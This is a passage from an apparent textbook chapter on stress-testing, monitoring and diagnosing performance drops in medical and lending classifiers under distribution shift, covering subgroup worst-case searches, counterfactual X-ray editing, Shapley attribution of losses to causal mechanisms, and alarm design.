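The hospital example goes back to Subbaswamy and colleagues, who search for a subgroup of existing patients instead of a shift in log-odds. The analyst chooses a share q of the patients and divides the variables into those that may shift, W, and those that must keep their distribution, Z. For a change in testing, W is the test order and Z contains disease and the patient's demographic details. The search then looks for the subgroup with the highest average loss:

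worst-case loss = max over h of E[h(W, Z) · ℓ] / q, with E[h(W, Z) | Z] = q

The function h gives each patient's chance of being in the subgroup. The condition on the right requires the subgroup to include the same share of every kind of patient, so it has the same mix of ages and the same rate of disease as the full sample.

They tried this on a model that diagnoses sepsis in emergency patients. Clinicians ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of patients at the hospital that supplied the data and for 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. The ordering rate was also 23% in the worst subgroup containing 39% of the first hospital's patients, so the researchers used the model's accuracy in that subgroup to forecast its accuracy at the second hospital. The actual accuracy was almost the same.

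The researchers used the second hospital's testing rate to choose the subgroup, but not the model's results there, so this is better evidence than a test on simulated drift. It is still only one comparison, and the match is less surprising than it looks. Only about 2% of patients had sepsis, so most of the extra 12% who got the test cannot have had it. Sepsis and test orders were therefore less closely linked at the second hospital, as they were in the worst subgroup. Accuracy is also a crude measure here, because a model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right about 98% of the time.

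Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely, though even doubling the testing rate reduced its performance only slightly. In every worst-case subgroup, the model was more accurate than qSOFA, a simple bedside score that hospitals already use. A second model, designed to tolerate changes in testing, was more stable, but its advantage was statistically significant only in subgroups of 10% or less.

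Thams and colleagues object that a reasonable-sounding subgroup can represent an absurd policy. For the 1,000 patients in the first table and a q of 20%, the subgroup must contain 100 ill and 100 healthy patients to keep the disease rate at one half. The table has 134 ill patients without a test and 134 healthy patients with one, and the classifier is most often wrong about these patients. The search can fill the whole subgroup with them. The subgroup then represents a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no ill ones, which is the policy that clinicians would have rejected in the first round above.

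Larger subgroups help only gradually. In this example, healthy patients are tested more often than ill ones in the worst subgroup unless it includes at least 54% of all patients. Analysts should therefore check the subgroup's testing rates, as Subbaswamy and colleagues did, before treating the classifier's accuracy in that subgroup as a forecast.

The subgroup method, however, does not require the analyst to choose a formula for the shift, so it can find a harmful pattern that a simple shift function would exclude. Thams and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary. A hospital could use subgroups to look for unexpected weaknesses and shift functions to estimate the damage from realistic policies.

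### Records that no weight can create

Both methods change how often each kind of record occurs, but they cannot change what is in the records. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model evaluated only on emergency-department data. No reweighting of that data can show how the model would perform in intensive care, because some events there never occur in an emergency department.

Faulty software causes a similar problem. In the music-streaming example, a fault recorded zero listening for subscribers who were still active. The old data contain no active subscribers with a recorded zero, so giving more weight to the zeros only gives more weight to people who had lost interest. In recent work on such faults, Leest and colleagues also tried optimal transport, which instead changes the recorded inputs and keeps each person's original outcome. Its estimate of F1 was off by 5 points for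 the software fault, but by 41 points when subscribers had lost interest. When both happened together, optimal transport was off by 36 points and reweighting by 11, while an estimate that assumed no change would have been off by 6.

A worst-case search that uses only one of these operations will miss changes of the other kind. This matters especially for medical images. Reweighting can change how many X-rays come from older patients, but it cannot show how those X-rays would look if taken on a new scanner. Thams and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly cover changes in how images with the same attributes look, so an analyst has to alter the images themselves to test for those changes.

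### Editing X-rays

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) do this with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step. They trained it on 487,680 chest X-rays. To edit an X-ray, the program adds noise to it, then removes the noise while following a written description, such as a radiologist's standard phrase for a normal scan.

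The analyst marks two areas on the image, an edit mask and a keep mask. The program follows the description inside the edit mask and, at every step, restores the original content inside the keep mask. It may make small adjustments elsewhere to avoid visible seams. The program then uses a separate model, which compares images with text, to discard edited images that do not match the intended change well enough.

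One experiment tested a COVID-19 classifier whose positive training images came from one collection and negative images from another. The classifier could therefore score well by recognising an image's source, for example from the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers removed the signs of disease from positive images and left the rest, including the markers, unchanged. A good classifier should classify the edited images as negative.

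Another experiment concerned pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. The drain is a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray, so a classifier may learn to rely on the tube. Only 16 images in the real test set showed a drain without a pneumothorax. The researchers created more than 600 such images by removing the pneumothorax and keeping the drain.

| Classifier | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images |
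|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, sources differ | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, one source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax, trained on images where drains are a clue | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, also trained to outline drains and collapsed areas | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The second and fourth rows are controls. The better classifiers mostly did not fail on the edited images, which is good evidence that the weaker classifiers failed because they relied on the wrong clues, not because the edits produced strange images.

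However, the two columns measure slightly different things. All the edited images are negative, so the last column shows only how often a classifier avoids a false alarm. A classifier that never reported disease would score 100%. The results reveal a serious fault, but they do not predict accuracy at a hospital with a normal mix of patients.

### Edits that change too much

A poor edit can make a classifier look better or worse than it is. Pérez-García and colleagues compared their method with LANCE, which edits images from a written description without masks. When they used LANCE to remove a pneumothorax, it also removed the chest drain, because the two usually appear together in the training data. A classifier that relies on drains would then correctly report no pneumothorax, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that it was robust.

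The opposite happened with a program that outlines the lungs. The researchers added signs of fluid to images of healthy lungs and compared the program's outlines with the original ones using the Dice score, which measures overlap and is 100 for a perfect match. The program scored 95.5 on the real images and 93.9 after edits with masks. It scored only 78.9 after edits with LANCE, but most of that apparent failure came from LANCE moving the borders of the lungs.

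Later studies have found similar side effects. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) shows that when existing editors add signs of fluid to an X-ray, they can also change the patient's apparent age and race. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that when an edit is designed to change a classifier's answer, it can be hard to tell whether the new image reflects how the classifier makes decisions, the generator's tendencies or a technical flaw.

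The problem complicates the results of *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which added diseases to normal chest X-rays using text alone. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, although the study included no real images for comparison. In all four existing models the researchers tested, adding one disease changed the predictions for the others. With Ark+, the least affected, adding a lung mass raised the estimates for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentile points.

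Cooke and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models use one disease as a clue for another, which is probably part of the explanation. But when the readers checked the edits for other diseases, they saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images for most diseases, and in 92% of those meant to show fluid in the lungs. A model that reports an enlarged heart on such an image may be right. A fairer test would use only the images in which the readers found no unintended disease.

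Masks prevent many of these side effects, but someone has to mark the images, and masks don't help with changes that affect the whole picture, such as ageing, which alters an X-ray in more than one place. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts an image generator to take the image's causes, such as age, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, as separate inputs. The program works out the remaining details of a real image, changes one cause, and regenerates the image with those details held fixed.

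No real image shows the same patient with only that cause changed, so the researchers rely on indirect checks. Regenerating an image without any change should return the original, and so should making a change and then reversing it. Other classifiers check whether the intended attribute changed and the rest did not. When Xing and colleagues changed the view, these classifiers detected the new view in 99.6% of images, the original sex in 94.8%, and the original status for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in only 72.6%. Three other generation methods scored between 71% and 76% on the pleural effusion check, so some of the errors may come from the classifier used for checking.

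### Checking the edits against real scanners

The most useful check is whether a classifier's performance on edited images predicts its performance on real ones. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one make of scanner and used a causal image generator to simulate the other make. They also tested the classifiers on real images from the other scanner, chosen to have the same mix of ages and pneumonia cases. They repeated the comparison for a change in patients' recorded sex, for a change in both scanner and sex, and for a mammography task with three new scanners.

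For comparison, they also applied five simple changes to the images, such as extra contrast or blur. The table shows the average error, in points, in the predicted change in performance. The X-ray scores are average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, and the mammography scores are AUROC.

| New condition | Causal edits | Best of five simple changes |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray, Philips scanner | 1.7 | 4.1 |
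| X-ray, IDC scanner | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| X-ray, IDC scanner and female patients | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| Mammography, Senograph 2000D | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Mammography, Lorad Selenia | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Mammography, Clearview CSm | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The causal edits did much better in three of these rows and about the same or slightly worse in the others. The comparison slightly favors the simple changes, because an analyst would not know in advance which of the five would do best. But the researchers applied each simple change at only one strength, and a different strength might have worked better.

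For every classifier, the edits correctly predicted that performance would fall on the Philips scanner and rise on the IDC scanner. Across all classifiers and both scanners, the predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best simple change. The 0.93 correlation is high partly because the two shifts moved performance in opposite directions. The rank correlation was 0.49, so the edits were less reliable for predicting which classifier would handle a shift best.

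The causal edits also underestimated some losses. On the Senograph scanner, the simple changes predicted almost no loss, yet their errors were only slightly larger than those of the causal edits, so the causal edits must have missed most of the real drop. A hospital could use such a test to warn that a new scanner may cause trouble, but not to decide whether performance will stay just above a safety threshold.

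The method also needs images from the new scanner. Stammel and colleagues trained their generator on images from every scanner in the study but did not use the diagnoses. This helps when a hospital has plenty of images but few confirmed diagnoses. It does not help with a scanner so new that nobody has collected images from it.

People still choose which edits to try. Pérez-García and colleagues note that this requires them to study the training data and guess how a classifier might fail. With dozens of attributes, an analyst would need a search like the one used for the faces, and each candidate change might require a new set of edited images.

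## Tracing an observed performance drop to its cause

Suppose new labels confirm that a hospital's classifier makes more mistakes than it did last year. A sequential alarm may have given the first warning, but it did not identify the cause. The hospital now has labelled records from two settings, before and after the decline, and wants to know what to fix. Records from two different hospitals would work equally well. According to the review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), most correction methods for medical AI apply a predefined remedy without diagnosing the cause of the decline.

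### Dividing the drop in two

The simplest analysis divides the change in loss between the inputs and their relation to the outcome. Let L_old(x) be the classifier's average loss on cases with inputs x under the old conditions, and L_new(x) the same under the new ones. Then

change in loss = (E_new[L_old] − E_old[L_old]) + E_new[L_new − L_old]

where E_old and E_new are averages over the old and new cases. The part in brackets is the effect of covariate shift, and the rest is the effect of concept shift, measured on the new cases.

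The formula gives a misleading result for the testing policy in the first section. Clinicians used to order a test for 70% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, and they now order it for 80% and 60%. Suppose a crude classifier labels every patient with an order as ill and everyone else as healthy. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of them ill, it used to mislabel 220 and now mislabels 520, so its error rate has risen by 30 percentage points. The formula assigns 15.2 points to covariate shift and 14.8 to concept shift. This would lead the hospital to look for two problems of about equal size, although only the policy changed.

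The result also depends on the order of the changes. The formula above changes the inputs first. If the analyst changes the relation first, concept shift accounts for 8.3 points and covariate shift for 21.7.

### Switching mechanisms from old to new

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides a classifier's performance drop among the mechanisms of a causal graph. The method has three steps.

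1. The analyst lists the mechanisms, one for each variable in the graph.
2. For every combination of mechanisms, the analyst estimates the classifier's loss in an imaginary setting where those mechanisms take their new form and the rest keep their old one.
3. For each mechanism, the analyst averages the change in loss from switching it, over every order in which the mechanisms could be switched.

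The average in the last step is the Shapley value, the same quantity that SHAP uses to divide a prediction among inputs. The hospital example has two mechanisms, P(disease) and P(order | disease). Switching P(disease) has no effect because 20% of patients are ill in both settings, while switching P(order | disease) adds 30 points whether it is switched first or last. The method therefore correctly assigns the whole drop to the ordering policy.

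No hospital has records from a mixture of old and new mechanisms, so Zhang and colleagues reweight the old records, as in the earlier budget-cut example. If several mechanisms switch, they multiply the weights together. The probabilities behind the weights are hard to estimate when a variable has many causes, so the researchers instead train a program to tell old records from new ones.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 records from each policy, and 800 in each set are from healthy patients. The odds that a healthy patient's record is new are then 1 to 1. Of the healthy patients with an order, 160 are in the old records and 480 in the new, so the odds for this group are 3 to 1. Dividing the second odds by the first gives a weight of 3, which equals the new ordering rate of 60% divided by the old rate of 20%.

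If the weights are accurate, the shares add up to the total change in loss. A mechanism gets a share of zero if it did not change or if its change does not affect the loss, and a negative share if its change helped the classifier. This is an advantage over earlier methods that explain a shift in the data rather than the change in loss, because the size of a shift is a poor guide to its harm. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes one such method, which divides the change in a variable's average in the same way.

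The number of combinations doubles with each added mechanism. Five mechanisms give 32, which is manageable, but 20 give more than a million, so larger graphs require approximations.

### Two changes that are worse together

Zhang and colleagues also derive the shares exactly for a simple linear case. The input X has variance 1, and the outcome Y is a slope times X plus noise. The model predicts Y = X, and the loss is squared error.

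In the old setting, the true slope is 1 and the average of X is 0, so the model's errors come only from noise. In the new setting, the slope is 0.5 and the average of X is 2. The model is now off by another 0.5X on each case, which adds 0.25X² to the loss. The average of X² is the variance plus the squared mean, or 1 + 4 = 5, so the loss rises by 1.25.

| Average input | True slope | Rise in loss |
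|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Changing the inputs first adds nothing, and changing the slope next adds 1.25. Changing the slope first adds 0.25, and changing the inputs next adds 1.00. Averaging the two orders assigns 0.50 to the inputs and 0.75 to the slope.

The attribution therefore assigns 40% of the rise in loss to the change in inputs, even though that change would have done no harm by itself. Zhang and colleagues consider this desirable because the two shifts compound each other. Without the change in inputs, the loss would have risen by only 0.25. But someone asked for the cause would probably name the slope, since a model with the correct slope would have handled the new inputs.

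The disagreement arises because "cause" can refer to different quantities:

| | Inputs | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if only this had changed | 0 | 0.25 |
| Loss removed by undoing this now | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Shapley share | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With two mechanisms, the Shapley share is the average of the first two rows. Only the shares add up to 1.25. The figures for undoing a change add up to 2.25 because most of the harm requires both changes. Undoing either one removes it, so that harm is counted twice.

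The middle row is the useful one for an operator deciding what to repair. Leest and colleagues call it the repair gain and estimate it by restoring one mechanism while leaving everything else in its current state. An operator who relied on the shares instead would expect repairing the relation to leave 0.50 of the extra loss, when it would actually leave none.

The shares also depend on the classifier. If the model had a slope of 0.75 instead of 1, it would be off by 0.25X in both settings, in opposite directions. The change in the true slope would then get a share of zero, and the change in the inputs would get the entire rise of 0.25, even though the inputs and the true slope changed in the same way for both models.

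### The same records with the arrow reversed

The method requires the analyst to supply the graph, and Zhang and colleagues give an example of why. A model predicts that Y is half of X. In one version, X influences Y, and the average of X rises from 0 to 2. In the other, Y influences X, and the average of Y rises from 0 to 2. The model's loss rises by exactly 1 in both versions, but the right explanation is a change in the inputs in the first and a change in the outcome in the second.

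The full records can help determine whether X influences Y or Y influences X. When only the cause's mechanism changes, P(effect | cause) stays the same while P(cause | effect) changes. An analyst who knows that only one mechanism changed can use this difference to find the direction. If both might have changed, the analyst needs outside knowledge, as when choosing between simulators that fit the same survey.

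If an analyst in the hospital example wrongly draws the arrow from test order to disease, the mechanisms become P(order) and P(disease | order). From the same records, the method assigns 18.5 points to the first and 11.5 to the second. The total is still 30, but staff would look for a change in the patients' illnesses that never happened.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of reversing the causal arrow in a linear example where only the slope had changed. With the correct graph, they attributed none of the performance change to the inputs, but with the reversed graph, they attributed part of it to each mechanism. They suggest that the second attribution may still be meaningful, though less succinct. That seems generous if the purpose is to decide which department should investigate.

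Experts on medical images also disagree about whether the causal arrow runs from image to label or from label to image. In a study of tissue slides from five hospitals, Zhang and colleagues draw it from image to label, because pathologists decide whether there is a tumour by looking at the slide. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) draw it from skin condition to photograph, because the disease produces what the camera records. Both choices are defensible, since the first study treats the label as a doctor's opinion and the second treats it as the disease. Most of the loss of accuracy between hospitals in the slide study was attributed to the images, but reversing the arrow would have changed the mechanisms to which the loss could be attributed.

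### A planted age shift in intensive care

Attributions are hard to check because the right answer is usually unknown. Zhang and colleagues therefore began with artificial data, including generated faces with nine attributes. They changed the mechanisms behind one to six of the attributes and checked whether the method attributed the largest shares of the performance drop to the mechanisms they had changed. The average score was 100% for one change, 72% for two, and between 85% and 93% for three to six. The scores for many changes are less impressive because picking six of the nine mechanisms at random would be right about 67% of the time. However, the scores may also understate the method's accuracy, since some of the changes may not have affected the classifier and the method should ignore those.

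They then trained a model to predict death using intensive-care records from four hospitals in the Midwestern United States. They applied it at four hospitals in the South, using only 250 Southern records to imitate a realistic deployment. Earlier work had found little loss of performance in this setting, so they introduced a shift by making patients under 63 five times as likely as older patients to be sampled for the Midwestern training data.

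The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.0366 higher, and therefore worse, in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of this difference, or 29.5%, to the age distribution.

The researchers then added more records from older Midwestern patients to the training data and retrained the model. Its score in the South improved by 10.8%, and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on both regions' records combined or on the few Southern records alone.

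The method thus found a real problem, and acting on the result helped, but the size of the share is less certain. The 36.6% is only a rough check on the 29.5%, because the attribution keeps the model fixed and the remedy replaces it. The method attributed most of the gap to other mechanisms, such as how vital signs depend on age and other demographic details. Nobody introduced those changes deliberately, so there is no known answer to check that part of the attribution against.

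A sample of 250 is also very small for estimating these shares. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of the linear case with known weights, the estimated share for the relation was typically off by about 0.18 with 200 records, an error at least as large as the share itself. The error was still about 0.12 with 10,000 records and fell to about 0.04 with 50,000. The intensive-care result is therefore good evidence that age mattered, but the 29.5% could be far from the true share.

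### Finding the patients who lose most

Few hospitals could draw a reliable causal graph of every variable in their records, but some methods need less. *ShapShift* (2026) describes one that only requires the analyst to divide the features into a base group and a group that depends on it. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, which needs no detailed graph and looks for subgroups with large performance losses instead of explaining the average loss.

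SHIFT runs two rounds of hypothesis tests. The user first chooses the smallest performance drop worth detecting, such as two percentage points, and the smallest subgroup that matters, such as 5% of patients.

In the first round, SHIFT looks for subgroups where performance dropped. The null hypothesis is that performance has not dropped by more than the tolerance in any subgroup of at least the chosen size. SHIFT tests this separately for covariate shift and concept shift, using the two-part formula above within each subgroup. To avoid flagging a subgroup by chance, it uses half of the data to identify the patients for whom performance seems to have dropped most and the other half to test whether it did.

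If a first-round test rejects its null hypothesis, SHIFT runs a second round to find variables that could explain the loss. For covariate shift, it gives one variable its new distribution and keeps the old relation between that variable and the others. For concept shift, it lets the outcome depend on the old risk estimate and the chosen variable. It then tests whether this partial shift accounts for the losses in every subgroup, to within the tolerance. The user can also test several variables together.

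In the second round, the null hypothesis is that the variable does explain the loss, and SHIFT flags the variable if the test fails to reject this. A flag therefore means the data have not ruled the variable out. With few records, the test rules out few variables, so a small hospital tends to get more flags, many of them wrong. Singh and colleagues suggest that extra flags may be preferable to missing the real explanation. They also recommend a minimum subgroup size of at least 100 patients.

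In simulations, SHIFT was much better than general shift tests at detecting a change in a small subgroup:

| Method | Concept shift detected | Covariate shift detected |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | 56% | 94% |
| Kernel independence test | 26% | 0% |
| MMD | 6% | 46% |

SHIFT was less good at identifying the subgroup, recovering the affected cases with an accuracy of 74% for the concept shift and 42% for the covariate shift. A hospital should therefore trust SHIFT's finding that some group has lost accuracy more than its description of who belongs to that group.

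### Emergency visits counted in two ways

The most convincing test of SHIFT used a model that predicts unplanned readmissions within 30 days for patients with heart failure. Singh and colleagues trained the model at an academic hospital and applied it at a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. The comparison used 7,468 records from the first hospital and 6,515 from the second, with 27 inputs.

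Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points on average, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the second hospital's patients. Multiplying 15.4 by 41.8% gives 6.4 points, so this subgroup alone could account for roughly the whole average drop if its share of patients was similar at both hospitals.

SHIFT's strongest candidate for both covariate shift and concept shift was the number of emergency-department visits. Singh and colleagues therefore suspected that the variable meant different things at the two hospitals. They checked how staff had extracted the data and found that the visits had been counted differently. After they corrected the count, the test for covariate shift no longer found a significant loss in any subgroup.

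A counting fault affects both tests. Suppose 30% of patients have had a recent emergency visit, and their readmission risk is 30%, compared with 10% for everyone else. If the second hospital's software misses half of the visits, only 15% of patients have one on record, so P(X) changes. The patients with no recorded visit now include some who had one, so their readmission risk rises from 10% to 13.5%, and P(Y|X) changes too. If the software recorded every visit but the hospital had fewer patients with emergency visits, only P(X) would change.

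The double flag is only a hint of miscounting, because the new testing policy also changed both distributions without any miscounting. Singh and colleagues describe the large loss among patients with many emergency visits as expected, because patients at a safety-net hospital use the emergency department for very different reasons. That may well be true, but an investigator who accepted it as the whole explanation would have left the software fault in place.

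The correction does not prove that the fault caused the whole drop. Singh and colleagues do not report the model's accuracy after the correction or the result of the repeated test for concept shift. Even if that test were no longer significant, some of the drop could remain. The case resembles an example from Butler and colleagues, in which developers train a model on body mass index measured in a clinic and users then enter patients' own estimates.

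SHIFT gave a less specific explanation in a second case, a model that predicts who has public health insurance. Singh and colleagues trained the model on census records from Nebraska and applied it in Louisiana, where its accuracy was 13.7 points lower on average and 19.4 points lower in a subgroup containing half the people. Demographic variables could explain the losses from both kinds of shift, but there were 15 of them.

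They then updated the model only for the affected subgroup, using the old predictions and the demographic variables. This targeted update reached an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.730 after retraining for everyone, though the confidence intervals overlap. It looked far better in one small group, with an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.42, but the researchers had chosen that group by searching for people for whom the general retraining did badly, so the comparison favours the targeted update.

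### Testing each mechanism for a change

Shapley values estimate how much each mechanism contributed to a drop. Schrouff and colleagues test only whether each mechanism changed. They add a variable for the setting to the causal graph, and an arrow from it to another variable means that the other variable's mechanism differs between the two settings.

To test whether a variable's mechanism differs between two settings, analysts first weight the records so that the variable's direct causes have the same distribution in both, then compare the variable's averages. In a hospital, for example, they would give both settings the same mix of ill and healthy patients and compare how often clinicians ordered a test. Any remaining difference must come from the ordering mechanism, because the difference in its causes is gone. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) also distinguishes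 a change that starts in a root variable and spreads through stable mechanisms from a change in a mechanism itself.

Schrouff and colleagues used the tests to investigate why models that were fair in one place became unfair in another. They trained one model to identify skin conditions from photographs and a few details about the patient, using cases from 17 sites in two US states, and then applied it to 1,843 cases from Colombia. They measured how often the right condition was among the model's top three guesses. The largest gap in this rate between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the United States and 12.86 in Colombia.

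The tests detected a change in every part of the graph. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. The prevalence of three of the 27 condition categories differed between the two groups even for patients of the same age and sex. The images also differed between the groups for patients with the same condition and demographics. For example, older women with one type of skin growth had a median of five photographs per case instead of three.

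The second model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days. The researchers trained it on general units at a Boston hospital and applied it to the hospital's cardiac units. They found changes in the patients' demographics, in five existing illnesses and in treatments, but no significant change in how test results, vital signs or length of stay depend on these factors.

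Schrouff and colleagues suspect that all the changes have one source, the reason for admission, which largely determines the unit a patient goes to. The data did not include the reason for admission, so the tests could identify the variables it affected but could not identify it as the source.

When so much changes between settings, a remedy designed for the first may fail in the second. The researchers adjusted the intensive-care predictions to equalise error rates across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap there fell from 7 points to 0.8, but in the cardiac units it grew to 11.4.

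The tests do not measure how much each change contributed to the unfairness, and their results depend on sample size, as those of input monitors do. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend using them to find potential problems rather than to certify that a mechanism is stable.

### Scanners and annotators

A classifier may perform worse on medical images from a new hospital because the images, the experts' labels or the disease rate have changed. A change in the disease rate can alter the classifier's outputs in much the same way as a new scanner, but methods that correct for a new scanner fail when the disease rate has changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) presents a method that distinguishes changes in the images, changes in the disease rate, and mixtures of the two.

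*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova et al., 2025) applies Shapley values to the harder task of outlining brain lesions in patients with multiple sclerosis. Experts often disagree about where a lesion ends, so a program can score badly at a new hospital because the experts there draw the outlines differently.

The data came from 53 patients at four centres, and seven annotators drew the outlines. In one experiment, the researchers trained the program on one annotator's outlines and tested it against the others'. In another, they trained it on three centres and tested it on the fourth. The table shows the average drop in Dice score, in points, that the method attributed to each mechanism, with the spread after the ± sign.

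| What the researchers changed | Assigned to annotation | Assigned to images |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 1.6 ± 7.1 |
| Imaging centre | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 6.5 ± 9.1 |

In both experiments, the mechanism that the researchers had meant to change had the larger average. But every spread is larger than its average, so the method could easily attribute the drop to the wrong mechanism in a single comparison, which is all that a hospital with a new scanner has.

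Gordaliza and colleagues attribute the smaller shares to real differences in the data, such as annotators having labelled different sets of cases. Estimation error is another possible cause, since there are so few patients. Gordaliza and colleagues' formula for the annotation weights compares images and outlines jointly but, unlike Zhang and colleagues' formula, does not divide out the change in the images alone. A new scanner could therefore count partly as a change in annotation. Gordaliza and colleagues recommend testing the method on artificial data where the correct shares are known.

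### What the records must contain

All of these attribution methods need labels from both settings. If outcomes take a year to arrive, so does the explanation.

The old and new records must also overlap, because reweighting cannot supply readings that the old records lack. An analyst can restrict the comparison to values that occur in both settings, but the patients left out may be the ones for whom the classifier fails. The formulas above also require a performance measure that is an average over individual cases, such as the error rate or Brier score. They do not apply directly to the AUROC, which compares pairs of patients.

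Variables missing from the records are a more serious problem, because the analyst may not know about them. Zhang and colleagues assume that the graph contains every relevant variable, but this was clearly untrue for the intensive-care units in Boston. Butler and colleagues list three possible sources of a change in P(Y|X): a changed causal mechanism, a shift in an unmeasured variable that influences both inputs and outcome, and a change in which people are included in the data. An attribution method that has only the recorded inputs and outcomes would report all three as concept shift, though they need different remedies.

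The graph may also leave out the software. A typical medical graph has variables for patients and their care, but none for the program that counts emergency visits. If that program is faulty, the method will attribute the performance drop to some mechanism that is in the graph, perhaps the one that determines how often patients seek emergency care. An analyst can prevent this by treating the true and recorded numbers of visits as separate variables, but the method needs data on both, and hospitals usually have only the recorded number.

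Staff therefore have to check the result against evidence other than the data that produced it. In the readmission case, they examined how each hospital extracted one variable, corrected the count and repeated the test. A suspected change in testing policy would take longer to confirm. Staff could compare the date of the drop with the dates of new guidelines and ask clinicians whether they had begun to order the medical test for different patients.

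## Combining stress tests and monitoring in hospitals and lending

Evidence that confirms the cause of a failure, such as the date of a new guideline or the rule a program uses to count visits, is easier to record in advance than to reconstruct afterward. A hospital or lender can therefore save time by planning its stress tests, monitors and investigations together. It also needs more than one method, because each misses failures that another can detect.

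### Which method finds which failure

| Failure | Input monitoring | Performance monitoring | Stress test before deployment | Attribution afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Yes, if the readings shift noticeably | Yes, once labels arrive, if it causes mistakes | Only if someone simulated that fault | Points to the reading; staff must inspect the sensor |
| New patient mix | Yes, if the records show the difference | Only if the error rate changes | Yes, if the old records include such patients | Yes, if old and new patients overlap |
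| Changed testing policy | Usually, through the number of orders | Yes, once labels arrive, if it causes mistakes | Yes, if the graph includes the reasons for testing | Yes, with the same kind of graph |
| Changed outcome definition | No | Yes, though the predictions are the same as before | Only if someone relabelled old cases | Yes, if staff can apply the old definition to new cases |
| Adaptive fraud | Only if the new scheme changes the inputs | Yes, once customers report it | Only for schemes someone thought of | Shows concept shift; investigators must find the scheme |
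| Treatment prompted by the model | No, unless treatment alters later inputs | Gives a false alarm without a correction | Yes, if the graph has an arrow from prediction to treatment | Only if the hospital records treatment and can estimate its effect |
| Unforeseen event | Only if it changes the inputs | Only if it changes the error rate | No, except by luck | In part, through the mechanisms in the graph |

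A change in the outcome definition is easy to overlook. Suppose a lender counts a loan as a default once it is 90 days overdue, then shortens the limit to 60 days. Loans whose borrowers catch up between day 60 and day 90 now count as defaults. Among customers with an average estimated risk of 5%, the observed rate rises to 7%, so the model seems to understate the risk. The lender can check this by applying the 90-day rule to the new loans. If the rate returns to 5%, the new definition explains the whole gap.

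### Listing and simulating the changes

Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples sees 70 patients a day. As before, 20% of them have the disease, and clinicians order the laboratory test for 70% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. Among those tested, 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy get a positive result. A simple classifier flags everyone with a positive result. It flags about 10 patients a day, with a precision of 78%. The hospital wants precision to stay above 70%.

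Clinicians, laboratory staff and data engineers first list the changes they consider plausible. An analyst then simulates each one and records how it affects the inputs and precision.

| Simulated change | Observed precision | Patients with a test order | Positive results among tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 30% | 48% |
| Clinicians test 40% of healthy patients | 64% | 46% | 38% |
| A faulty instrument gives 40% of the healthy patients tested a positive result | 64% | 30% | 59% |
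| Only 10% of patients have the disease | 61% | 25% | 37% |
| Treatment prevents half of the outcomes among flagged patients | 39% | 30% | 48% |

The new testing policy and the faulty instrument lower precision equally, but they shift the share of positive results in opposite directions, so an input monitor could suggest which has happened before any label arrives. It can't settle the question, because several changes can happen together. Effective treatment doesn't change these inputs, so the hospital must record which flags led to treatment and perhaps hide a few flags at random.

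### Alarms and early labels

The simulation also helps set the alarm. Precision reaches its breaking point of 70% when clinicians test 30% of healthy patients, which means 38% of all patients have a test order. The PSI for this shift is only 0.03, which counts as no substantial change under the usual rule of thumb. A better alarm for this hospital would go off when more than 35% of a week's 490 patients have an order. It would give a false alarm about once every two and a half years and would detect a true share of 38% in about nine weeks out of ten.

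The alarm could also go off for a harmless reason. If 30% of patients were ill, 35% would have an order, but precision would rise to 86%. The hospital needs labels to be sure, and it can get some early by choosing five patients a day at random, whether or not the classifier flagged them. A specialist who does not know the prediction diagnoses each patient within three days, instead of the usual 30. Patients who had no test may need one.

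The hospital needs 29 healthy patients to detect a rise in their testing rate from 20% to 40%, if we apply the sample-size formula for precision to testing rates. To find that many, it would have to sample about 36 patients. It would then detect the rise after about 11 days, compared with about 35 days if it waited for the ordinary diagnoses of flagged patients. Detecting a rise to only 30%, the breaking point, would take about a month with early labels and 47 days without them.

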